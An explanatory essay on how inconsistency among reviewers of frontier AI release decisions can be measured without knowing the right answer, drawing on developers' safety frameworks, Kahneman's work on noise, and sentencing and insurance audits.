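# Measuring Inconsistency in AI Release Decisions When the Right Decision Is Unknown

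## What is decided when an AI model is released, and why is it hard to say afterwards whether the decision was right?

A release decision is a developer's choice to release an AI model in full, release it with restrictions, delay it, or withhold it. For the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models, the choice depends on a few extreme dangers. The model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems, or might do serious damage without anyone directing it. Since September 2023, developers have published policies for dealing with such dangers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

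A release decision is a commitment to act. It rests on judgments, which are assessments of how things stand, for example that a model would let a novice make a known pathogen, but it also depends on what people want. Judgments and decisions both draw on a dossier, the evidence and argument about one model: test results, expert opinions, descriptions of the safeguards, and the reasoning that connects them. A reviewer is anyone who judges a dossier, with or without the final say. Inconsistency is when reviewers reach different judgments or decisions on the same dossier, whatever the cause. A second reviewer is enough to detect it, but finding out which reviewer was right requires ground truth, an independent record of the correct answer, and there is hardly any for release decisions.

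### The steps of a release decision

General risk-management standards separate accepting a risk from finding and analysing it, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision to deploy as separate from both. Developers' procedures make similar distinctions. The two followed here are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is the more detailed, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI still described its framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

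OpenAI first runs automated tests for dangerous capabilities on every model the framework covers. The tests measure proxies for these capabilities. For biological weapons, the proxies are how well the model supplies sensitive information at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and how well it troubleshoots laboratory work. Before each test, staff set a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available software around it, because a determined attacker would also try to get past refusals. Even so, OpenAI regards any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If doubt remains, the company can have experts try to get harmful help from the model, run laboratory studies, or add tests by outside organisations.

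The developer then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, makes this judgment. Its members read a report on the test results and may conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research. They consider the scores but are not bound by them. Under the rule, they make a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes their view of how sound the tests were.

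The thresholds leave much to judgment. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Google DeepMind's threshold, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, concerns help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale". Someone has to decide how much help is meaningful, because test scores alone can't settle it. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. In the same comparison, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of risk assessment is still changing.

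Numerical thresholds reduce the need for judgment but don't remove it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that automate AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress in AI doubles its pace for reasons that probably relate to automation. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing scale, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain. But people still have to judge what the pace would have been without AI, and whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change. In February 2026, under an earlier wording, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Verdicts on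 thresholds can also change quickly. OpenAI could not rule out the top level of cyber capability for its model Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Within a month, after gathering more evidence, it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

If a model has crossed a threshold, reviewers must judge whether the safeguards suffice. OpenAI staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, and report how well the safeguard works and what risk remains. They might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under pressure, that monitors would catch an abuser in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. The safeguards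 must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI gives no figure for how unlikely such harm must become. The group also considers the risk that other developers' models already create, so its verdict can depend on facts outside the model.

For the comparable step, Anthropic relies on argument. It recommends that all AI developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but does not guarantee that it will. It acknowledges the drawback that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

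Some risk always remains when a model is released, and somebody has to accept it. At OpenAI that is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot block a release, and leadership may decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which is a question of value that further testing cannot answer. If the case for release relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the danger anyway, the report also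 needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps oversee the company.

The dossier may consist of several documents. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, and adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Release may also happen in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own protections. Anyone who later asks others to judge the same dossier will first have to establish what it contained and on which day.

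A company can also choose something between full release and withholding. OpenAI can admit trusted users first and add others later, limit how much each customer may use, or check identities. For a model at its highest level, "Critical", the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic used to have a comparable rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current version promises delay in narrower circumstances, mainly when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases the company remains free to pause and says it would "strongly consider" it. Two conscientious executives could apply that clause to the same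 model and reach different decisions.

Discretion of this kind is common in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most kept discretion over major steps, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The scores depend on the scorers' judgment and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. They also measure only written commitments, so actual practice could be stricter. The finding about wording is harder to dispute because anyone can check it against the policies.

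A written procedure can specify who decides, but the people in those roles may change. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and the company expects that role to rotate. Different people may therefore review dossiers submitted a year apart.

### Why no answer key arrives

Reviewers in many trades eventually learn whether their judgments were right, and a weather forecaster learns by the next evening. Someone who approves an AI model for release may wait years and still learn almost nothing about whether the decision was right, for several reasons that compound one another.

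The harms in question are rare, and some have never happened. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the outcome could not have come about with the tools of 2021, and it acknowledges that safeguards may have to reduce the risk of harms "that have never been realized". When a harm is rare, its absence is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is either safe, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, or dangerous, with a 1 in 100 chance, and that a reviewer considers the two equally likely. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.9999 if the model is safe and 0.99 if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, one such year lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.9999), or about 49.75%. The reviewer would need about 220 such years to get down to 10%.

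Adding up the years that many models have gone without causing severe harm is of limited help, because the models differ. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were safe in the tracked areas because they were too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards. The absence of severe harm in that period is little evidence of whether safeguards can contain a model strong enough to cause it.

Nobody observes what the other decision would have led to, either. If a company withholds a model, nobody learns whether releasing it would have harmed the public or what benefits the public missed. If a company releases a model and an attack follows, people will still dispute whether the attacker could have managed with a rival's model or a textbook. The rules for release depend on such comparisons too. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a novice using the model with an imagined novice without it, and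 Anthropic's argument from other companies' systems compares the world with one that lacks Anthropic's model.

The system being judged also keeps changing after release. Developers repair safeguards as users find ways around them, and attackers improve too. Stelling and colleagues point out that better software around a model, or a new method of attack, can call for new safeguards even if the model has stayed the same. By the second year, people are using a system that the original reviewers never saw. It is also easier to show that a below-threshold verdict was wrong than that it was right. The verdict was wrong if users get the model to display a dangerous ability above the threshold, but if nobody does, the ability may be absent or nobody may have tried hard enough.

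Even a catastrophe would not settle whether releasing the model was right. If a reviewer put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and judged the benefits worth it, a single catastrophe does not prove the reviewer wrong. There is a fact about what a model can do, even if it is hard to establish. But whether the release was right also depends on how much weight the benefits and the harm deserve, and people who agree on every fact can disagree about that.

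Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that frontier AI can do the same, because an irreversible or global harm would leave little opportunity to apply the lesson. Smaller failures do appear quickly, but treating them as a proxy for severe ones requires further assumptions. Developers can also review their own decisions. Anthropic has promised to do this for certain internal deployments, asking whether the decisions still "appear reasonable" in light of new information. Such reviews are useful, but they give only the same company's second judgment of its own decision.

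### The target seen from behind

The book *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, has an example that fits this problem. Several people shoot at a target. From the front, a viewer can see both bias, which is the average error of all the shots, and scatter, which is how far apart they land. The shots may, for instance, land low and to the left on average. From the back, the viewer can see the holes but not the rings or the bullseye. The viewer can still measure the scatter, but can't tell whether the shots centre on the bullseye or a foot away from it.

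When several reviewers judge the same dossier for a release decision, we can measure how much their verdicts differ without knowing the right decision. Kahneman made the same point about measuring scatter when he told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, "You don't have to know the correct answer". However carefully we study the verdicts, though, they can't reveal bias, and reviewers who agree closely may all be making the same mistake.

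Kahneman reserves the word noise for variability that an organisation does not want, typically because it means to give consistent judgments. He contrasts this with the useful differences in a team whose members bring different expertise and make partial judgments. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, is supposed to hold a diversity of perspectives. If its biologist worries about laboratory protocols while its security specialist worries about stolen model files, the group is working as intended. But if the same dossier would lead to release under this year's members and to delay under next year's, with nothing else different, that is noise, unless the company is content for the group's answer to depend on who its members are.

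In his conversation with Nesterak, Kahneman said that nobody can identify noise in a particular judgment, because it exists only as a spread across many. He called it "completely invisible" in singular decisions, those that an organisation makes once with no close repetition. A developer that releases a model in the ordinary way produces only one judgment, so there is no spread to measure until someone gives the same dossier to further reviewers who do not know what the first ones concluded.

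## What does disagreement prove about error when nobody knows the right answer?

Suppose two reviewers read the same dossier, and one puts the chance of a severe harm at 1 in 1,000 while the other puts it at 1 in 50. At least one of them is wrong, whatever the true figure is, so their disagreement sets a minimum on error. The size of that minimum depends on whether the reviewers gave numbers or verdicts. If a case has more than one acceptable answer, disagreement may not prove any error.

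### Estimates on a scale

Say that several reviewers estimate what percentage of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help. Each reviewer's error is the estimate minus the true percentage. The bias, *b*, is the average of these errors. A reviewer's error is then *b* plus a remainder, *r*, which is the distance between that reviewer's estimate and the average estimate. Squaring the error gives:

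(b + r)² = b² + 2br + r²

Now average this over all the reviewers. The remainders average out to zero, because they are distances above and below an average, so the middle term vanishes. That leaves the error equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the estimates, the square root of the average of *r*². If the true percentage were different, every error would shift by the same amount but each *r* would be unchanged, so noise can be calculated without knowing the true percentage.

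Kahneman told Nesterak that the equation was "completely trivial" and also extremely important. It implies that mean squared error can never be smaller than noise². If the reviewers' estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is at least 10 points whatever the right answer is, though one reviewer may still be exactly right.

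Suppose the true figure is 30% and two reviewers say 30% and 50%. Their average is 40%, which is 10 points too high (the bias), and each reviewer is 10 points from that average (the noise). The squared errors are 0 and 400, which average 200, or 10² + 10². If the reviewers move closer together, to 35% and 45%, the bias is still 10 but the noise falls to 5. The squared errors are now 25 and 225, which average 125, or 10² + 5². The pair is more accurate by this measure, even though the reviewer who was exactly right is now 5 points off, because squaring gave so much weight to the other reviewer's 20-point error. Prospect's *Signal failure*, a critical review of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, calls this result counterintuitive, since the narrower spread no longer includes the right answer.

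The gain from reducing noise doesn't depend on the true figure. If the true figure were 0%, the bias would be 40, and the same reduction in noise would cut the mean squared error from 1,700 to 1,625. The gain is still 75, but it is much smaller relative to the error that remains. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's claim that reducing noise helps as much as reducing bias by the same amount. That is true if the amounts are measured in squared units. With a bias of 40 and noise of 10, taking 5 points off the noise lowers the mean squared error by 75, but taking 5 points off the bias lowers it by 375. Kahneman told Nesterak he suspects that noise is often the larger problem. Nobody can check this for release decisions, because the bias is unknown.

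All of this assumes that bias stays the same when noise falls, but it may not. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes a meeting where the boss gives her forecast first and her colleagues drift towards it. If our two reviewers would have said 30% and 50% but both adopt a boss's 60%, the noise disappears and the mean squared error rises from 200 to 900. The book concedes, as Hai-Jew reports, that some ways of reducing noise may "produce systematic bias". If reviewers agree more after a developer changes its procedure, the developer can't tell from that alone whether their estimates have improved.

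### When squared error is the wrong measure

Squaring errors is a choice that goes back to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss in the late 1700s. In his *Book Review* (2021), the economist John Kay objects that the average comes out best only because the book defines error using squares. The example above partly supports him. If we measure error by its plain size, the first pair of estimates is off by 0 and 20 points and the second by 5 and 15. Both pairs average 10, so reducing the noise doesn't reduce the average error. By this measure, moving estimates towards their average helps only when they lie on both sides of the truth.

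Squaring also treats overestimates and underestimates alike. The book acknowledges that the two rarely do equal harm in practice, and Prospect quotes its example of a company estimating the maximum load of an elevator, where "underestimation is costly, but overestimation would be catastrophic". In a release decision, by contrast, the worse error is underestimating a model's danger, which could kill people, while overestimating it delays a useful product.

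A spread of judgments is not safer than convergence merely because errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, though Prospect infers that it may be. If each extra point of error adds at least as much harm as the one before, moving estimates towards their average cannot raise the average harm, even if the harm is far greater in one direction. Moving them together can raise the average harm when harm jumps at some point, as it does when a cable snaps or when a company has to choose between releasing a model and withholding it.

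Suppose a company releases a model only if the risk of a severe harm is below 10 in 1,000. The true risk is 12 in 1,000, so the company should withhold the model. One reviewer estimates 4 in 1,000 and would release it. Another estimates 14 and would withhold it. Their mean squared error is 34. If both move to their average of 9, the mean squared error drops to 9, but both would now release the model, so the share of wrong verdicts doubles. The error equation therefore suits estimates of risk, but yes-or-no release decisions need a separate argument.

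### Verdicts

Suppose ten reviewers judge one dossier. Seven say the developer should release the model and three say it should not. If only one verdict can be right, either three or seven reviewers are wrong. We can't tell which from the votes alone, but we know that at least three are.

We can also count disagreement in pairs. Ten reviewers form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them match one of the seven with one of the three, so pairwise disagreement is 21/45, or 47%. As Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly, if two doctors make different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. Likewise, every pair of reviewers that disagrees includes at least one who erred, so the average error rate is at least half the pairwise disagreement, here about 23%. Counting the votes directly gives a higher minimum of 30%, but the pairwise method still works when an organisation has lost the individual votes and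 knows only how often its reviewers differ.

When reviewers have more than two options, the minimum number who must be wrong can be higher. Suppose four say to release in full, three to release with restrictions, two to delay and one to withhold. At most four can be right, so at least six are wrong. This count treats all errors as equal, though if full release was right, a reviewer who chose restrictions was closer than one who chose to withhold.

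Counting mistaken verdicts can be misleading when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose, in the seven-to-three case, that approving a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one. The seven approvals carry a total weight of 700 if release was wrong, while the three blocks carry a total weight of 3 if it was right. The disagreement proves that some verdicts were mistaken, but not how serious the mistakes were.

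### Agreement on a mistake

Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove they are right, because they may all be wrong. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the legal scholar Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. Then a third judge joins who decides every case correctly. Two of the three pairs of judges now disagree on every case, so pairwise disagreement rises from zero to 67%, while the error rate falls from 100% to 67%.

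If more judges like the third one join, disagreement eventually falls again. With eight judges who are always right and two who always err, 36% of pairs disagree and the error rate is 20%. If eight always erred and two were always right, 36% of pairs would still disagree, but the error rate would be 80%. Fischman concludes that inconsistency can't be used to compare how well two courts, or one court in two periods, follow the law. The same goes for two developers' review boards, because the board with less disagreement may be the better one, or its members may share more mistakes.

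Reviewers of an AI model can all make the same mistake because they read the same dossier. If testers failed to draw out a dangerous ability, ten careful reviewers may see the same low score and all conclude that the model lacks it. Giving the dossier to ten more reviewers would not expose the problem. A shared method can mislead people in much the same way. Kay blames the financial crisis partly on bankers and regulators who trusted risk models over experienced judgment. Those models relied on historical data that the banks' own practices had made irrelevant.

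One argument for trusting a consensus in law does not apply to dangerous capabilities. Some theorists hold that law is a social fact, made up of what the legal community accepts, so nearly all judges could hardly be wrong about it at once. Fischman mentions this as a possible way to put an upper limit on judicial error. But whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen does not depend on what the reviewers believe.

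### Disagreement that is no mistake

Kay's main objection is that many decisions, unlike the cases so far, have no single right answer. He points to criminal sentencing, which the book treats as a leading example of noise. A sentence may be meant to deter, punish, reform, or keep an offender from offending again, and conscientious judges give these aims different weights. Kay argues that if two judges impose different sentences for that reason, neither has made a mistake, and the average of all judges' sentences deserves no special authority.

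The same objection applies to release decisions, because reviewers who agree on every fact may still disagree on whether the benefits are worth the risk. Without the premise that only one verdict can be right, their disagreement no longer proves that at least three of the ten reviewers are wrong. Fischman treats cases with no single right answer as a separate quantity, and the more of them an observer accepts, the less error disagreement proves. The book also says, in a passage that both Hai-Jew and Prospect quote, that its error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, because the idea of error depends on a true value. Prospect asks how sentencing can then be noisy at all.

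In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) count differences between judgments as noise only when the judgments should be identical. They also allow for what they call bounded disagreement, in which professionals may be expected to differ somewhat, though less than people differ in matters of taste. How much difference is acceptable is, they write, "itself a judgment call". But they maintain that noise is undesirable even when the goal is "a more complex trade-off between values".

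Consistency is desirable even where nobody is in error, and Fischman gives two good reasons from law. People can plan only if they can predict how officials will decide, and it seems unjust for a defendant to get a longer sentence than an equally guilty one merely because a harsher judge heard the case. A developer could make the same complaint if a regulator judged its AI model more harshly than another with an equivalent dossier.

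This reply preserves the concept of noise, but unwanted variation in value judgments then shows only that an organisation is inconsistent, not that any reviewer was mistaken. The definition also requires someone to say which variation is unwanted, and people inside the same system may disagree about that. Sentencing guidelines were binding on American federal judges until 2005, when they became advisory. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its earlier level and that the judges were happier, because they thought their individual sense of justice was the right way to decide sentences.

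A developer can avoid that dispute by deciding in advance who sets the limit on acceptable risk. If the company sets it, a reviewer who applies their own limit adds noise, even if they understand the facts perfectly. If the company leaves the limit to its reviewers, their differences over it are legitimate, and only their differences over the facts count as noise.

Kay goes further and argues that differences in judgment are useful, because they let a society try many approaches and keep the ones that work. His examples depend on feedback. Insurers with good underwriters outperform their rivals, and engineers reached the moon after much small-scale trial and error. Release decisions offer little feedback about severe harms, and a mistake could be large. Differences among reviewers may still help a developer that hears them all before deciding, but it seems unlikely that the developer could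 learn afterwards which judgments were good.

### Asking about the danger and the limit separately

A single verdict of "release" or "withhold" mixes a belief about danger with a view of how much danger is acceptable. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, show how to separate the two with the example of a nuclear power plant. They distinguish how many cancers a year the plant will cause from how many would be acceptable in exchange for its electricity. For an AI model, reviewers could estimate the chance that release leads to a specified harm within a year, and state the highest chance they would accept given the benefits.

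In the risk-management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses how likely or severe the harm is. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), however, AI companies did not then seem to set limits on risk itself. Where they had defined what was too dangerous to release, they had based the definition on what a model can do. Anyone who judges whether a model's help is "meaningful" is therefore answering the factual question and the question of acceptability at once.

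Four invented reviewers show how much a verdict can hide. Risks are in chances per 1,000.

| Reviewer | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | Release |
| B | 2 | 1 | Withhold |
| C | 8 | 5 | Withhold |
| D | 8 | 10 | Release |

A and B agree about the danger and differ only over the limit, so their opposite verdicts are no evidence of error. A and C accept the same limit but differ about the danger, so at least one of them has misjudged it. A and D both say "release" and would count as agreeing, though D thinks the model is four times as dangerous as A does. If the company imposed a limit of 5, A and B would release and C and D would withhold. The vote would still be two against two, but they would now disagree only about the danger, so exactly two reviewers would have to be wrong.

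The factual question needs careful wording. Mazur tested this in the 1970s in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Marino and Becker, who opposed the lines, had argued with experts on the other side for three years with almost no direct contact. Mazur acted as referee, collecting statements of the disputed facts and passing criticisms between the two sides. In their first list, Marino and Becker claimed that the lines' fields "can" cause biological effects and were "likely" to do so. Most of the experts on the other side found these claims too vague to test. In the revised list, Marino and Becker predicted that people exposed to a specified type of line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress and other measurable ways. Two of the four experts on the other side now found the claims specific enough to reject, a third still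 thought them almost impossible to judge and suggested improvements, and the fourth did not comment.

The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker believed that one of the experts considered biological effects impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not. The experts who favoured the lines then refused to debate the factual claims, partly because they feared that a public debate would lend their opponents credibility. This was a single trial, and the referee later wrote it up with two of the disputants. It suggests that hostile experts can agree on what they disagree about, but it does not show that they will resolve the disagreement.

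"Significantly help" in a developer's policy has the same weakness as "likely" in the power-line dispute. Reviewers could instead predict how many of 20 novices would finish a given procedure within a week, with the model and without it. Their values may still affect the answer, for instance if they raise an estimate because they want the company to be careful. Mazur and colleagues claim only that people can remove the blatant value judgments, not that they can separate facts and values completely. A developer can also check whether each reviewer's verdict fits the risk they estimated and the risk they would accept. Someone who estimates a risk of 2, accepts a risk of 5 and still votes to withhold the model has a reason that they didn't give in either answer.

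## How is a noise audit carried out?

In a noise audit, several people each judge the same cases alone, and the auditors measure how much their judgments differ. Kahneman and colleagues proposed the method in a 2016 Harvard Business Review article, which opens with a similar comparison. A customer of a global financial services firm accidentally sent the same application to two of the firm's offices. Employees at both offices had the same guidelines, but they returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. A planned audit makes this comparison deliberately, with more people and usually more cases.

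### Preparing the cases

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein set out the procedure in an appendix to their book, and The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises it. The organisation first assembles a team that includes experts in the kind of judgment under study, a project manager, and a senior sponsor who is responsible for the quality of those judgments.

The team needs a type of judgment that any of several people could be assigned to make. Kahneman's examples, in his conversation with Nesterak, include emergency room doctors and underwriters, the insurance staff who decide what to charge for a policy. What happens to a patient or customer shouldn't depend on who is on duty. If the team compares people with different jobs, their answers may differ because their jobs do, and that difference isn't noise.

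The experts then write the cases. The Uncertainty Project considers this the most important step, because nobody will trust results from cases that don't resemble the real work. According to a guide from EWOR, a programme for company founders, a case can be either a short list of facts or a detailed summary. In either format, if a case omits information people normally rely on, each participant will have to guess it, and some of the measured spread will come from those guesses. The team will probably find more noise than the organisation has in its daily work if it picks only borderline cases, and less if it picks only easy ones.

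Using more than one case also helps. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly about an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same accounts for a single company and asked what the company was worth. Any two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average, far more than the firm's leaders had imagined. But one case can't show whether an analyst who gave a high value always does so, which would be level noise, or saw something special in that company, which would be pattern noise.

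Participants need a precise question. Kahneman recommends asking for a dollar figure or another definite prediction. On a vague scale, two people can both answer "high risk" and mean different things, so the audit misses their disagreement. They can also choose different words for the same level of risk, so the audit records a disagreement that doesn't exist. Sibony's example is staff appraisals, where raters differ over what "an outstanding performer" means even when the form defines it.

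Before anyone judges a case, the team shows the design to the organisation's leaders, invites objections, and asks them to commit to accepting the results. The Uncertainty Project suggests also asking them how much disagreement they expect between two people and how much they would accept. Leaders who skip this step can decide afterwards that any result is about what they expected, or that the cases were unrealistic. Knowing how much disagreement leaders would accept also helps to settle which variation is unwanted.

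### Collecting and analysing the judgments

Participants work separately but at the same time, for instance over half a day. According to Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise*, the firms in the 2016 audits ran the whole exercise in one day to keep information from leaking. If participants compare notes, their answers converge and the audit underestimates the noise. Many organisations already hold case conferences, where colleagues meet to discuss a difficult case. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that these would be ideal for a noise audit if everyone first studied the material and wrote down a judgment. Usually one person prepares the case, and the others converge on that person's view.

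The team tells participants that the exercise is a "decision making study" and does not mention noise, because people who know the team will compare their answers might give the answers they expect from their colleagues. The team also promises not to share individual answers, but it still has to know which answers came from the same person, perhaps by using code numbers, to separate level noise from pattern noise.

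A thorough audit includes some cases twice, with names and incidental details changed, to test whether participants judge them the same way both times. People often contradict themselves. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that fingerprint examiners changed their opinions when they saw the same prints again weeks later. Without repeats, this occasion noise gets mixed up with pattern noise, because a judgment that someone made in a bad mood looks just like a settled opinion about that case. Repeats are hard to fit into half a day, though. Participants may recognise a case they saw two hours earlier and give the same answer, but waiting several weeks gives them time to talk to one another.

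Participants explain their answers only after the last case, presumably because explaining one judgment could change how they approach the next. EWOR's guide suggests open questions about what mattered most, a list of the facts to rate by importance, and questions about similar past cases. Without these explanations, the team will learn that people disagree but have little idea why, so it won't know whether to rewrite a policy, train staff or provide better information.

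The team first measures the spread of judgments on each case, then divides it into level noise, pattern noise and, if the team repeated cases, occasion noise. It compares the result with what the leaders said beforehand and uses the participants' reasons to look for causes.

### The insurance company

*Noise* describes an audit that two of its authors ran at an insurance company. Underwriters each set prices for the same policies, and claims adjusters, who decide how much the company should pay out, each valued the same claims. The underwriters apparently judged five cases. That number comes from getAbstract's *You’ve Got a “Noise” Problem and You Don’t Even Know It*, which calls them adjusters but gives the result that other accounts report for the underwriters.

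To compare two judgments, the auditors divided the gap between them by their mean. If one underwriter would charge $9,500 for a policy and another $16,700, the gap is $7,200 and the mean is $13,100, so the two prices differ by 55%. Dividing by the mean allows disagreements about cheap and expensive policies to be compared.

According to strategy+business, that 55% was also the median difference among the company's underwriters, and the median among its claims adjusters was 43%. The company's executives had expected about 10%, which would mean prices like $9,500 and $10,500. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much expert judgments vary, the median answer was also 10%.

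One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The estimate included business lost by charging too much and losses on policies sold too cheaply, since these losses don't cancel out. But it was a guess, and nobody could check it from the audit without knowing the right prices.

Other financial firms had similar results. In a blog post on the 2016 article, Collins reports differences of 34% to 62% at one firm and 46% to 70% at another, averaged over all pairs of employees. These figures probably don't represent companies in general, because a firm that agrees to a noise audit may already suspect a problem.

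The measure works well for prices but can mislead when people estimate probabilities. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of a severe harm at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 50. Their estimates differ by 181%. Had they estimated the chance of no severe harm instead, they would have said 99.9% and 98%, which differ by only about 2%. The reviewers disagree by the same amount in both cases, so an auditor who uses this measure has to report whether the question asked for the chance of harm or the chance of no harm.

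### Sixteen defendants and 208 judges

The insurance audit is known mainly for its headline figures. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) gives much more detail about a study of American federal judges, though it was published decades before anyone used the term noise audit. The researchers tried to reach every active federal district judge with at least a year's service (Forst and Rhodes, 1982). In autumn 1979, professional interviewers questioned 264 judges for about 90 minutes each, mostly in the judges' chambers. The main analysis covers 208 of them.

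Each judge sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. A card gave seven facts about each one. Six were the same for every offender: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, criminal record and part in the crime, whether the offender had pleaded guilty, and how much money was involved. The seventh was whether a robber had used a weapon or whether a fraudster belonged to a criminal organisation. On one card, a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no record had followed the lead of others and pleaded guilty. The robbery brought in less than $1,000, but a victim was seriously injured. Judges could impose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine, and gave the time the offender should actually serve.

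The researchers gave each fact one of two extreme values, such as either no criminal record or one with a dozen arrests and four convictions. They balanced the combinations so that they could estimate the effect of each fact separately. They could then divide the variation in sentences into three parts: differences between the cases, differences in how harsh the judges were across all the cases, and interactions, mainly judges giving different weight to the same fact.

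| Decision | Differences between cases | Overall differences between judges | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

Differences between the cases explain less than half of the variation in prison terms. Differences in judges' overall severity explain 21%, and differences in the weight they gave to particular facts explain another 23%. About half of that 23% comes from disagreement over how serious robbery is compared with fraud. Clancy and colleagues did not trace the remaining 11% to a particular source.

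The mean prison term was seven years. Clancy and colleagues do not report a typical gap between two judges, but it can be estimated from their figures. The squared deviations they attribute to judges and to interactions total 61,901. Dividing by 3,328 sentences (208 judges times 16 cases) gives 18.6, and the square root is a standard deviation of 4.3 years among judges sentencing the same offender. Leaving out the untraced 11% lowers the standard deviation to 3.8 years. Either estimate is large compared with the effect of the crime itself, since bank robbers received on average five and a half years more than fraudsters.

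Clancy and colleagues call the disagreement over whether to imprison "modest", which describes the 10% that came from some judges being readier to imprison than others. But the 53% that came from interactions includes disagreement about which offenders to imprison. Two judges who each imprison half of the offenders have the same overall severity, even if they never choose the same ones. The researchers did not work out how much of the 53% came from this kind of disagreement.

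The judges seem to have been unaware of much of this. Forst and Rhodes report that in the same survey, only half of the judges thought unwarranted disparity occurred even some of the time, compared with nearly 90% of prosecutors and defence lawyers. Like the insurance executives, the judges rarely saw what a colleague would have done with the same case.

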